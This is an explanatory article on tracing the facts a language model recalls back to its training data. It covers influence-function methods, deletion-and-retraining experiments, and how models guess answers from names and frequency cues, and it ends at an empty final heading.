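# Facts that language models recall without any single training document that states them

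## What it means to trace a recalled fact to a document

Fact tracing is the task of finding the documents in a language model's training data from which the model learned a particular fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) named the task. A language model is a program that predicts text, and its developers train it on a corpus that may hold hundreds of millions of documents. After training, it can answer many factual questions without consulting any of them. Anyone who wants to correct a wrong answer, or to pay the people whose writing supplied a right one, has to find where the answer came from. This is simplest when one document states the fact in the words and order of the question, but often no document does.

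### How a model holds a fact and how researchers test for it

Training begins by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on the document is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so the loss is higher when the model gave those tokens lower probabilities. The training procedure then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights (its internal numbers) that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. After a step on "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", the token "Poland" becomes a little more probable after "Warsaw is the capital of". The model uses the same weights for all its other predictions, and once trained, it has no index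 linking those weights to documents.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Warsaw, capital of, Poland). A template turns the triple into a test. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, wrote templates by hand for 97 relations, so that (Carleton College, country, USA) becomes the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:". The model passes if it continues with "USA" or an accepted variant. Other tests offer a fixed set of candidates and check which one the model assigns the highest probability. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used a benchmark of this kind, BEAR, with 7,731 triples, three templates for each and 5 to 60 candidate objects. They counted a fact as learned only if the right object ranked first under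 all three templates. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) compares the model's score for the true object with its score for one wrong object.

These tests can give different results. A model may rank the right object above its rivals but write something else when completing the sentence freely. Results can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a model that answers correctly after "The capital of X is" but fails after the list item "Capital of X:". Saying that a model knows a fact is therefore shorthand for saying that it produced the object under a particular test.

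### Two meanings of "source"

Suppose a corpus contains two documents about an imaginary novelist. Document A reads "The Glass Harbour was written by Mira Solen". Document B reads "Mira Solen was born in Tarvik". No document states where the author of The Glass Harbour was born.

A training document is a stating document for a fact if a reader could learn the fact from its text alone. Document A is a stating document for who wrote the novel, and document B is one for where Solen was born. Neither is a stating document for where the novel's author was born, because a reader with only A would not know the town, and a reader with only B would not know about the novel.

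An influential document is one whose removal or down-weighting would change the model's answer, whether or not it states the fact. Document B states Solen's birthplace, but deleting it may change nothing if a hundred other pages state it too. A page listing other writers from Tarvik could be influential without mentioning Solen, because it could make "Tarvik" a more probable ending for any sentence about a novelist's birth. A careful reader can find the documents that state a fact using only the corpus, but influence depends on the particular model and how it was trained. For this reason, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, separate "fact tracing", the search for text that supports an output, from "behavior tracing", the search for the data that caused it.

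### Measuring influence

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it. Write *z* for the document, *q* for the query (a prompt together with its answer), θ for the weights after training on everything, θ₋z for the weights after the same training without *z*, and *L* for the loss. The leave-one-out effect is

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z,q) = L(q,\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\theta)$$

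A positive value means that removing the document made the answer less probable, so the document had been supporting it. The value is hard to compute exactly because each document requires a complete training run, and the corpus Chang and colleagues used has 365 million passages. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that even approximations that retrain on random subsets of the data need hundreds of runs.

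Influence functions, which come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, estimate the same quantity from a single trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. Give document *z* a tiny extra weight ε in the training objective and ask how the best-fitting weights would shift. To a first approximation they shift by −H⁻¹∇L(z) for each unit of ε. Multiplying that shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss. Removing one of *N* documents amounts to setting ε to −1/N, the two minus signs cancel, and the result is

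$$\mathrm{LOO}(z,q) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The last term, ∇L(z), is the document gradient. It has one number for each weight in the model, which measures how the document's loss would respond if that weight changed. The query gradient, ∇L(q), measures the same for the query. *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move in different directions. Its inverse, H⁻¹, damps movement in directions where the rest of the training data tightly constrains the weights and amplifies it where the constraint is weak. The ⊤ marks a dot product, which reduces the two lists to one number. That number is large and positive when training on the document and training on the query would push the weights the same way, after the correction for curvature. This method takes considerably less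 computation than retraining, because the first two terms are computed only once per query, after which each document requires one gradient and one dot product. Computing the document gradients for a whole corpus still takes a lot of computation, and Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of their model's training data.

The derivation assumes that training has brought the weights to a unique minimum of the loss. Large networks violate this assumption because many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and developers stop training before the loss settles. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an estimate of how the model would shift if a document were given extra weight while the model stayed close to its present weights and outputs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) likewise treats its scores as responses to up-weighting a sentence, not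 as direct predictions of retraining without it. The leave-one-out effect is itself an unreliable benchmark. Sindlinger and colleagues note that it varies with the randomness of retraining and can miss effects that only a group of documents has. A high influence score is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a document is influential.

No one can invert the full Hessian of a model with billions of weights, and the main attribution methods (procedures that score training documents by their estimated effect on one output) differ largely in how they avoid having to. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to models of up to 52 billion parameters, approximates the Hessian one layer at a time, building each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones and then correcting its scale. TRAK approximates the whole network by a linear classifier with randomly compressed gradients as inputs, because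 such classifiers have a leave-one-out formula that is quick to compute. TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, also compresses the gradients. It approximates the Hessian from how gradient components vary together across examples, and rescales every gradient to the same length so that documents with large gradients do not rank near the top for every output.

The usual baseline is BM25, a formula from the search-engine literature that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight than common ones. It does not use the language model. A BM25 search for "The author of The Glass Harbour was born in Tarvik" would probably rank both A and B highly, because one contains the title and the other contains the town.

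### The first benchmark

Akyürek and colleagues needed questions for which they already knew the right documents, so they taught mT5, a pretrained multilingual model, additional facts by fine-tuning it on Wikipedia sentences annotated with the facts they expressed. They kept the questions that mT5 answered incorrectly before fine-tuning and correctly after it, reasoning that the model must have learned each fact from the sentences that stated it. They then tested whether attribution methods ranked those sentences highest. They measured this by mean reciprocal rank, which scores each question 1 if a sentence stating the fact ranks first, 1/2 if the highest such sentence ranks second, and so on, then averages the scores.

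BM25 scored 77.6 out of 100, compared with 62.4 for the best gradient-based method and 67.7 when that method was combined with a comparison of the model's internal representations. The model-based methods scored lower even though they had the easier task of reordering a shortlist guaranteed to contain the stating sentences. On a companion set of invented facts about entities with interchangeable names ("entity-4", "IV-entity"), the gradient method scored 100 and BM25 scored 87.7. Akyürek and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. Real questions share names with the sentences that answer them, which helps word matching, and mT5 had already been trained on much of Wikipedia, so fine-tuning on a partly learned fact left little gradient to detect. Jiao and colleagues later found support for the first explanation. When they replaced entities in the supporting texts with related but wrong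 ones, such as Google with Microsoft, a plain comparison of gradients on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 63% of the supporting texts in its top fifty, compared with 31% for BM25.

A deeper problem is the assumption that a model learns a fact from the sentences that state it. Akyürek and colleagues noted that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that gives his birthplace as Honolulu, and that their annotations would mostly miss such sentences. Park and colleagues tested the assumption on 50 questions that a small mT5 model answered correctly. When they removed the Wikipedia abstracts that TRAK ranked highest and fine-tuned again, accuracy fell by 34%. Removing the abstracts annotated as stating the facts lowered it by only 12%, and removing those that BM25 ranked highest lowered it by 10%. Annotation errors may explain some of this gap, but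 Park and colleagues think they are unlikely to be the only cause.

### Tracing facts through a whole pretraining corpus

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, and fine-tuning adds relatively few. Chang and colleagues traced facts to pretraining data instead of fine-tuning data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through English C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens, and tested it on 5,415 fact triples. For each triple, TrackStar and BM25 ranked all 365 million passages in the corpus against the prompt and its correct answer.

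Chang and colleagues measured separately whether a passage stated the fact and whether it influenced the model. For the first, they used another language model as a judge. In a manual check, 13% of the passages it had accepted and 11% of those it had rejected turned out to be misjudged. For the second, they trained the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. They call this the tail-patch test.

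BM25 ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. TrackStar did better on the tail-patch test, where its top ten passages raised the probability of the answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's. A parallel experiment used 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, some annotated with the facts they express. In that experiment, sentences annotated as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose. The passages that best document a fact were largely different from those that most affect the model's answer, although the overlap grew with model size.

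The tail-patch test measures the effect of one more exposure to a passage at the end of training, not the effect the passage had when the model first trained on it. A sentence that taught the model a fact early on may have little effect when repeated. TrackStar's advantage also doesn't hold in every test. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) reports a similar test on a small GPT-2-style model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. The test traced whole generated sentences and counted changes in either direction. A training step on BM25's ten best passages changed the probability of the sentence by 57%, while a step on TrackStar's ten best changed it by 8.9%, about as much as a step on ten random passages. The gap is wide, though the test used only 25 queries and left out one of TrackStar's corrections.

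Gradient methods are weak partly because the gradient of the ordinary loss on a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. The words that express a well-learned fact therefore add almost nothing to a document's score. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. On invented facts taught to a 4-billion-parameter model, recall of the right documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On the benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues, removing the documents selected by the modified EK-FAC and retraining cut accuracy by 46%, compared with 30% for the standard version. The measured gap between the documents that influence a recalled fact and those that state it therefore depends partly on the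 estimator.

Many of the passages that TrackStar retrieved have an intelligible connection with the answer, so estimation error does not explain everything. For facts whose subject and object appear together in a hundred to a thousand C4 passages, close to 40% of its top ten passages stated the fact, and roughly another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Some passages merely repeat the answer, which may raise its probability in any context. Others share a name with the subject. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia. Some give an example of the same relation between different entities. For "Disneyland is named after", the passage said that a place called Gerlaw City was named after Robert Gerlaw. For the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, TrackStar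 retrieved a passage recording his birth in Amsterdam, from which Dutch is a reasonable inference. Some results were noise, such as a podcast about comics for the city where Cadillac was founded.

Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar mixture in a much smaller model trained on Wikipedia. They ranked sentences for each fact using K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC. Of the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact, 66% named only one of its two entities and 19% named both. Part of this imbalance is explained by sentences with a single entity being far more common in the corpus.

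### Routes to an answer that no document states

Suppose a model trained on documents A and B completes "The author of The Glass Harbour was born in" with "Tarvik". It may have combined the two documents. The prompt is a two-hop question, which means that answering it takes two facts joined by an entity the question does not name. Here that bridge entity is Mira Solen, and if the model answers at once, without writing her name, the process is called latent recall. If it did combine the documents, it needed both, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them. Park and colleagues suggest that some of their own results arose this way. For example, a model that has learned that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt can name the pyramid's country without a training sentence that states it.

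The model may also have made an educated guess. Perhaps "Solen" resembles surnames from the region around Tarvik, or the corpus gives Tarvik as the birthplace of most novelists who write about harbours. The documents behind a correct guess need not mention Solen or her book. If document B were removed, no document would state her birthplace, but a model could still infer it by combining hints, such as an interview in which Solen recalls walking to school past the old ferry dock and a travel guide that places the dock in Tarvik.

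Even the two simple facts can lack a single source document. Solen's birthplace might appear in dozens of wordings ("the Tarvik-born novelist", "a native of Tarvik"), each enough to teach the fact, so deleting any one would change nothing. The variety itself may matter, since *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models trained on varied examples of a fact used it more flexibly than models trained on one repeated statement. The birthplace might also appear only in another language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model still answered many questions in Persian after the researchers had removed every Persian sentence that named both the subject and the object of the fact. The model could have learned those answers from English text or from Persian sentences that named only one of the two.

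The order in which a document presents a fact also matters. Document A names the novel before its author, so a model trained on A alone may well fail to answer "Which novel did Mira Solen write?", where the author comes first. This failure is known as the reversal curse. If the model answers correctly, a document that puts Solen's name first is a more likely source than A.

Finally, some documents may contribute only the ability to respond to a certain kind of prompt. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, two models received identical training on a set of new capitals. When prompted in the list style, one almost never produced the right capital, while the other did so for 97.7% of the facts. The difference came from what each model had learned before this training. In the same way, a page of short entries about other people could determine whether a model answers "Birthplace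 of Mira Solen:" correctly, even though only document B gives the town.

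## What models still know after the stating sentences are removed

The most direct way to find out whether a model needs the sentences that state a fact is to delete all of them, train again and ask the same question. Deleting them as a group can reveal a dependence that the leave-one-out effect misses when many pages state the same fact. With *S* for the deleted set, the group version of that effect is

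$$L(q,\theta_{-S}) - L(q,\theta)$$

In practice, researchers usually record only whether the model still gives the right answer.

A wrong answer after the deletion is easier to interpret than a correct one. If the retrained model fails, and chance differences between training runs do not explain the failure, then something in the deleted sentences was necessary given the text that remained. If the model still answers correctly, the deleted sentences were not necessary, but the original model may still have learned the fact from them. The retrained model could have learned it from other text that added little while those sentences were present. A correct answer also means little unless the deletion removed every statement of the fact, which is hard to guarantee.

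### Deleting the sentences and training from scratch

Sindlinger and colleagues ran this test on two corpora. They trained a 356-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They kept only the facts from the BEAR benchmark whose subject and object appear together in at least ten sentences of the corpus, because a model has little chance of learning the rest. That left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia. The Common Corpus model passed BEAR's three-template test on 113 of its facts, and the Wikipedia model passed on 659.

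For each known fact, the researchers deleted every sentence that named both the subject and the object, including by alias or demonym (a word such as "Polish"). They also deleted sentences that named only one of the two, if that entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences. Without that limit, filtering out a fact about France would have removed every sentence that mentioned France, and the retrained model might have done worse just because its training text was so different. The filter removed 0.61% of the sentences in Common Corpus and 1.20% of those in Wikipedia. The researchers then trained new models from scratch on the remaining text.

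Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points on Common Corpus, from 18.8% to 15.1%, and by 3.2 points on Wikipedia, from 20.5% to 17.3%. These net changes conceal larger movements in both directions:

| Corpus | Known before | Still known | Lost | Newly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 113 | 61 | 52 | 30 |
| Wikipedia | 659 | 398 | 261 | 158 |

The models lost 46% and 40% of the facts they had known, so the deletion had a considerably larger effect than the fall in accuracy suggests. More than half of the known facts still remained. In a smaller run, a smaller model trained on 1.3 billion tokens of Common Corpus lost 40 of 73 facts.

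The newly correct facts are odd, since nobody added any text about them. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute them to how the benchmark ranks a fixed list of candidates. If the full model wrongly ranked Warsaw first as the capital of the Czech Republic, deleting sentences about Warsaw could lower its ranking and move Prague into first place without the model learning anything more about Prague.

Chance probably accounts for some of the changes too. The full and filtered models started from the same weights but were trained on their data in different random orders, and each was trained only once. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through a single training run on Wikipedia and found that it forgot facts between checkpoints, including some whose two entities appeared together in over a thousand passages. If chance can add facts, it can also remove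 them, so the deletion may not have caused all 261 losses on Wikipedia. Training a second model on the complete corpus in a different order would show how many facts are gained or lost without any deletion.

The scoring rule also affects the result. Sindlinger and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens, which favours short names because every extra token lowers the total. When they averaged over tokens instead, accuracy after the deletion fell from 7.9% to 7.1% on Wikipedia and rose from 7.4% to 8.9% on Common Corpus. Averaging has its own biases, but the difference shows that many of the facts counted as known count as known under only one scoring rule.

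The same researchers applied the method to grammar, and it worked much better. After they deleted sentences containing words such as "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negation or a question, the largest model's accuracy on those words fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For "himself" and similar pronouns, it fell from 75% to 50%. A short list of word forms covers nearly every instance of these patterns, but there are too many ways to say where someone was born to list them all.

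Sindlinger and colleagues assume in their design that a property is "carried by specific training examples" which a filter can separate from the rest, and they call this an idealisation. If a model assembles a fact from many documents, none of which states it, deleting sentences that state the fact doesn't isolate the text the model learned it from.

### What influence functions returned for the lost facts

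The lost facts are a fairer test of attribution methods than the surviving ones, because the deleted text probably did matter for many of them. For each lost fact, Sindlinger and colleagues searched the deleted sentences and a sample of five million others. They scored each sentence by its influence on the true statement minus its influence on the same statement with a wrong object. Subtracting should cancel whatever supports both versions equally, such as a general tendency to mention capitals.

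On average, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both entities on Common Corpus, and at most 26% on Wikipedia. In K-FAC's rankings for Wikipedia, most of the others named one entity, and about a fifth of the top ten were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments' high ranks to rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a large weight. Between 4% and 9% of the sentences stated the relation for a different object, for example by giving the capital of Germany when the question was about France.

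Some of these apparent misses may be correct. The deletion removed many sentences that named only one entity as well as those that named both, but the precision score counts only sentences naming both as hits. If the model lost a fact partly because sentences about the subject alone were removed, an attribution method would be right to rank those sentences highly. Deleting the two kinds in separate runs would show how much each contributed.

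### Changing one stretch of training

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did separate them in *Rewriting History*, using a design that needed less computation. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data in order, along with saved copies of the model from different points in training. The researchers took a saved copy, altered the next stretch of text, and repeated only that part of training. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the unaltered documents.

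The researchers chose facts that the model first answered correctly at the end of that stretch and still answered correctly at later checkpoints. The facts covered 12 relations, and the model again ranked a set of candidate objects. In one version of the experiment, the researchers replaced every document in the stretch that named both the subject and the object with an unrelated document, usually of exactly the same length. This changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. In a broader version, they replaced every document that named either entity, which changed 17.3% to 43.7%. They repeated each run five times because identical runs gave slightly different results when spread across several processors.

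Without the documents that named both a fact's subject and its object, accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a majority baseline, which always picks the most common object for the relation. Replacing every document that named either one prevented both the 1-billion-parameter and the 7-billion-parameter model from learning these facts at all. Accuracy on all other facts barely changed, so general damage from losing so much text is unlikely to explain these results. Documents that name the subject and object together therefore help a model learn a fact, but documents that name only one of them also help.

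The reverse experiment suggests the same conclusion. When the researchers moved documents naming both entities from the following stretch of training to an earlier point, the model learned more of the facts early, but not all of them. In the original run, it had learned all of them by the next checkpoint.

A document can also name both entities without stating the fact. Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge samples of the documents they had matched, and only a fraction of those naming both entities contained enough information to answer the question. Many of the rest were just on the same topic. The deletion therefore removed much text that stated nothing relevant, and it may have missed statements of the fact that were worded differently.

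Many questions have no subject and object to search for, so for three multiple-choice benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge, Nadkarni and colleagues instead removed the documents that a search method ranked as most relevant to each question. They tried BM25 and DPR, a dense retrieval method that compares numerical representations of the question and the document and so can match texts that share few words. The table gives percent accuracy on only the questions the model had learned in the chosen stretch, so the starting figures are high.

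| Model and benchmark | Original text | BM25's documents replaced | DPR's documents replaced | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

Removing the documents BM25 chose lowered accuracy more in all six cases, and GPT-5 also judged those documents relevant more often. But accuracy always stayed at least about 20 points above the baseline, so search methods evidently find some of the documents that matter for these answers, but not all.

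### Where the surviving answers could come from

The simplest explanation is that the deletions missed some statements, because writers rarely repeat a full name. Gottesman and colleagues labelled phrases throughout English Wikipedia with the entities they refer to, and their examples for Buffalo, New York include "the Queen City", "this city" and "his hometown". Of about 400 million mentions, at least 82 million came only from coreference resolution, which groups the phrases in a document that refer to the same thing. The rest came from hyperlinks and a system for recognising names.

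Adding aliases to a search is only a partial remedy. Gottesman and colleagues compared their annotations with ordinary text searches for 1,000 entities. The annotations retrieved more correct passages for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the search. Searches that included aliases did worse than searches for the standard name alone, and when they ignored capital letters, the share of correct passages fell as low as 27%. One listed alias for Buffalo, for example, is "City of Light", which most writers use for Paris. An alias-based filter like that of Sindlinger and colleagues probably misses some statements and deletes sentences about something else.

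It is less clear how much a model learns from the mentions that such a filter misses. Gottesman and colleagues looked at facts whose entities appeared together in more than ten passages. The facts their model answered correctly had a slightly higher share of passages naming both entities explicitly, and the gap was wider for facts whose entities appeared together in more than a thousand passages. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model learns less from "his hometown" than from "Buffalo". If so, missed pronouns and descriptions would account for only part of the knowledge that survived filtering.

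A fact can also be split between neighbouring sentences, as in "Mira Solen published The Glass Harbour at thirty. She was born in Tarvik." Neither sentence names both Solen and Tarvik. The filter of Sindlinger and colleagues works one sentence at a time, but its rule for rarer entities handles many of these cases. If Solen and Tarvik are both rare, the filter removes both sentences. If only Solen is rare, it removes the first, and "She" no longer refers to anyone. Both sentences remain only if both entities are common, or if the text uses a form missing from the alias list, such as a surname alone. Nadkarni and colleagues largely rule out split facts as an explanation, because they replaced any document that named both entities, however far apart the names were.

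Chains of facts across other documents can also explain surviving facts mainly where both entities are common. To work out a novelist's country from her town, a model needs one text linking the novelist to the town and another linking the town to the country. If either the novelist or the country is rare, the filter of Sindlinger and colleagues deletes one of these links, at least where the text uses a recognised name. Comparing survival rates for rare and common entities would be an easy way to test this. The co-occurrence experiment on OLMo 2 leaves chains intact, and Nadkarni and colleagues list them among the possible reasons for their result.

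Earlier training is a problem only for the OLMo 2 experiments. Sindlinger and colleagues trained their filtered models from scratch, so the deleted sentences could not have affected the weights. Nadkarni and colleagues changed only the latest stretch of training, and the model may already have been trained on the same statements many times. That earlier exposure was not enough by itself, since the model answered every chosen question wrongly at the start of the stretch and learned none of the answers when all mentions were removed. But it could have brought the model close enough to learn the answers from a few documents about the subject alone.

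*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) partly fills this gap by intervening in pretraining. Suppressing the part of the training signal linked to entities almost eliminated the models' recall of facts without a supporting text, but they could still answer well from a text supplied with the question. This agrees with the OLMo 2 experiment that removed all mentions. Neither experiment shows which mentions the models learned the facts from, because both interfere with sentences that state a fact, partial hints and links in a chain at the same time.

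The study that removed Persian sentences left open the possibility that its models learned the facts from text in another language. This matters little for Sindlinger and colleagues, who used English corpora. Ranking artefacts are harder to dismiss. Both groups asked their models to choose among fixed candidates, so a model can still choose an answer because the deletion weakened the alternatives. Repeated runs make chance a less likely explanation for the OLMo 2 results, but they don't rule out ranking artefacts.

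A model can still guess in both designs if some mentions of the entities, or of similar ones, remain. Picking evenly at random would pass all three BEAR templates for at most about one fact in a thousand, but a model can favour common answers or take cues from a name. The majority baseline accounts only for the most common answer. Nadkarni and colleagues' examples include "Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari" and "Colchester Community Stadium is owned by Colchester", which a model could complete without any document that states them.

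## Guessing the answer from names and other surface cues

A model that completes "Ferrari 365 is a product of" with "Ferrari" may have guessed correctly from the name without having learned the fact. Researchers began to ask how common such guesses are after *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. The paper reported that BERT, an early language model that learned by filling in hidden words, captured facts about as well as a database that software had extracted from text. Later work showed that BERT could get many of those questions right without knowing anything about their subjects.

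### The cues

The simplest cue is a name that contains the answer. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, found such names in 12% of the LAMA questions they examined and in 81% of those asking for a product's manufacturer, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by".

People's names reveal less, but they still suggest a language or a country. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, who were also French-speaking actors. These errors suggest that BERT was guessing from the names, even though its answer about Marais would have looked like knowledge on its own.

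Some answers are also much more common than others. Cao, Lin and colleagues calculated in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) that the five most common answers to each LAMA relation cover 48% of its questions on average. A model that favours frequently mentioned birthplaces will often be right about people it has never come across.

The wording of the prompt can also make particular answers more likely. Cao and colleagues tested BERT-large with two prompts for the city where a person worked. It was right 11% of the time with "x used to work in y" and 40% of the time with "x was born in y", although the second prompt is about birthplace. The places that BERT tends to predict after "was born in" happened to match the common answers in the test.

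Finally, a model may take its answer from a related entity. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 XL invented names. The model connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology. The researchers suspect that it confused these names with those of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. Relatives often share a nationality or birthplace, so answers taken this way can be correct.

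### How much the cues contribute

Poerner and colleagues measured the effect of names by deleting the questions that names made easy. They first removed questions whose answer appeared in the subject's name. For questions about people, they then asked BERT to complete sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language:". They removed the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three completions for any part of the person's name. The smaller BERT model's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after the second.

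Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received a single vector for each entity instead of its spelled name. Deleting the questions lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 29.1% to 28.2%. The deleted questions were therefore easier mainly for a model that could use the spelling, which makes it less likely that they were easier just because they were about better-known subjects.

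Cao and colleagues built WIKI-UNI, a set of questions with the same 41 relations as LAMA but with every answer to a relation equally common. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Part of that fall may be because the facts in WIKI-UNI are more obscure, so the distribution of BERT's predictions is stronger evidence of guessing. The five most common correct answers to each relation accounted for only 8% of the WIKI-UNI questions, but BERT gave one of its five most common predictions for 52% of them, nearly as often as on LAMA (58%). When the researchers hid the subject and left only the prompt, the distribution of predictions still correlated above 0.6 with the distribution with the subject included for more than half of the relations.

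Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, asked whether such patterns in the training text cause the predictions or merely accompany them. Retraining models on altered text would have been too expensive, so they estimated the effects from existing models and word counts. Let *X* be 1 if an object appears with the subject more often than any other object does, and 0 if not. Let *Y* be 1 if the model predicts that object, and let *Z* stand for other factors that influence both, such as the overall number of times the pair appears together. The standard adjustment compares cases with the same *Z* and then averages over its values:

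$$P(Y\mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y\mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

The notation *do(X)* means setting *X* by intervention. The causal effect is the difference between the results for *X* = 1 and *X* = 0. The object that appears most often with a subject is frequently the correct answer, so the researchers added prompts that pair the same subject with a different relation, such as "Safari was sold to" alongside "Safari is a product of". A model that predicts Apple for both is probably ignoring the relation.

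When an object was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the training text, this raised the smaller BERT model's chance of predicting it by 18.5 percentage points. Appearing most often with the prompt's wording raised the chance by 12.4 points, and the presence of the exact sentence in the training text raised it by only 3.0. The effects varied greatly between relations. Averaged over 25 retrained versions of BERT, the effect of appearing most often with the subject was about 58 points for manufacturers and capitals but 2 points for birthplaces. These estimates are reliable only if the researchers accounted for every important common cause, which they could not test.

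Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, hid a factual word in a Wikipedia sentence, such as the date of Columbus's death, and then hid other words to see how much the model's prediction changed. Hiding the words next to the blank changed the prediction much more than hiding "Columbus" and "died", the words that determine the answer. But when the researchers rephrased the questions, the model answered more accurately and consistently on facts for which it relied more on the determining words.

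Larger and newer models than BERT also rely on frequency, at least early in training. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At the earliest saved checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, frequency in the training text was the best predictor of the model's choice in 15 of 18 versions of the task. For country areas, the true values became the best predictor only after about 400 billion tokens. In separate experiments with 163-million-parameter models, making country names equally common weakened the early preference for frequent ones. A correct answer early in training can therefore be a guess, even if the model later gives the same answer from knowledge.

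### A worked example

Suppose a model takes a test in which it must choose the birthplaces of people named Solen from 30 candidate towns. Of all the Solens, 35% were born in Tarvik, 35% in Ostrel, and the remaining 30% are split evenly among the other 28 towns. The model has learned these proportions but nothing about any individual. It always chooses the town with the highest share, breaking ties at random.

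| Test | Random choice | Surname alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among all 30 towns | 3.3% | 35% |
| True town against a random wrong town | 50% | 83% |
| True town against a wrong town with the same share | 50% | 50% |

The 83% is an average over two groups. For the 70% of people born in Tarvik or Ostrel, the wrong town almost always has a lower share, and the model is right 98% of the time. For everyone else, the wrong town usually has the same share, and the model is right 47% of the time. A model that has learned nothing about these people therefore scores well when the wrong answers are random, but closely matched wrong answers remove this advantage entirely.

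The choice of baseline also changes the estimate of how much a model has learned. If it has learned a share *k* of the facts and guesses the rest with accuracy *g*, its overall accuracy is

$$a = k + (1-k)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

Suppose the model answers 48% of the 30-town questions correctly. If we use random choice as the baseline, we estimate that it has learned 46% of the facts. If we use the 35% accuracy of guessing from the surname, the estimate falls to 20%. Subtracting 35 from 48 would give only 13%, because it leaves out the facts that the model has learned but could also have guessed.

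The formula assumes that the model is no more likely to learn guessable facts than other facts. Without that assumption, the learned share could be anywhere from 13% to 48%. It would be 13% if the model learned only facts that guessing from the surname would get wrong, and 48% if it learned every fact it answered correctly.

### Correct answers with no matching sentence

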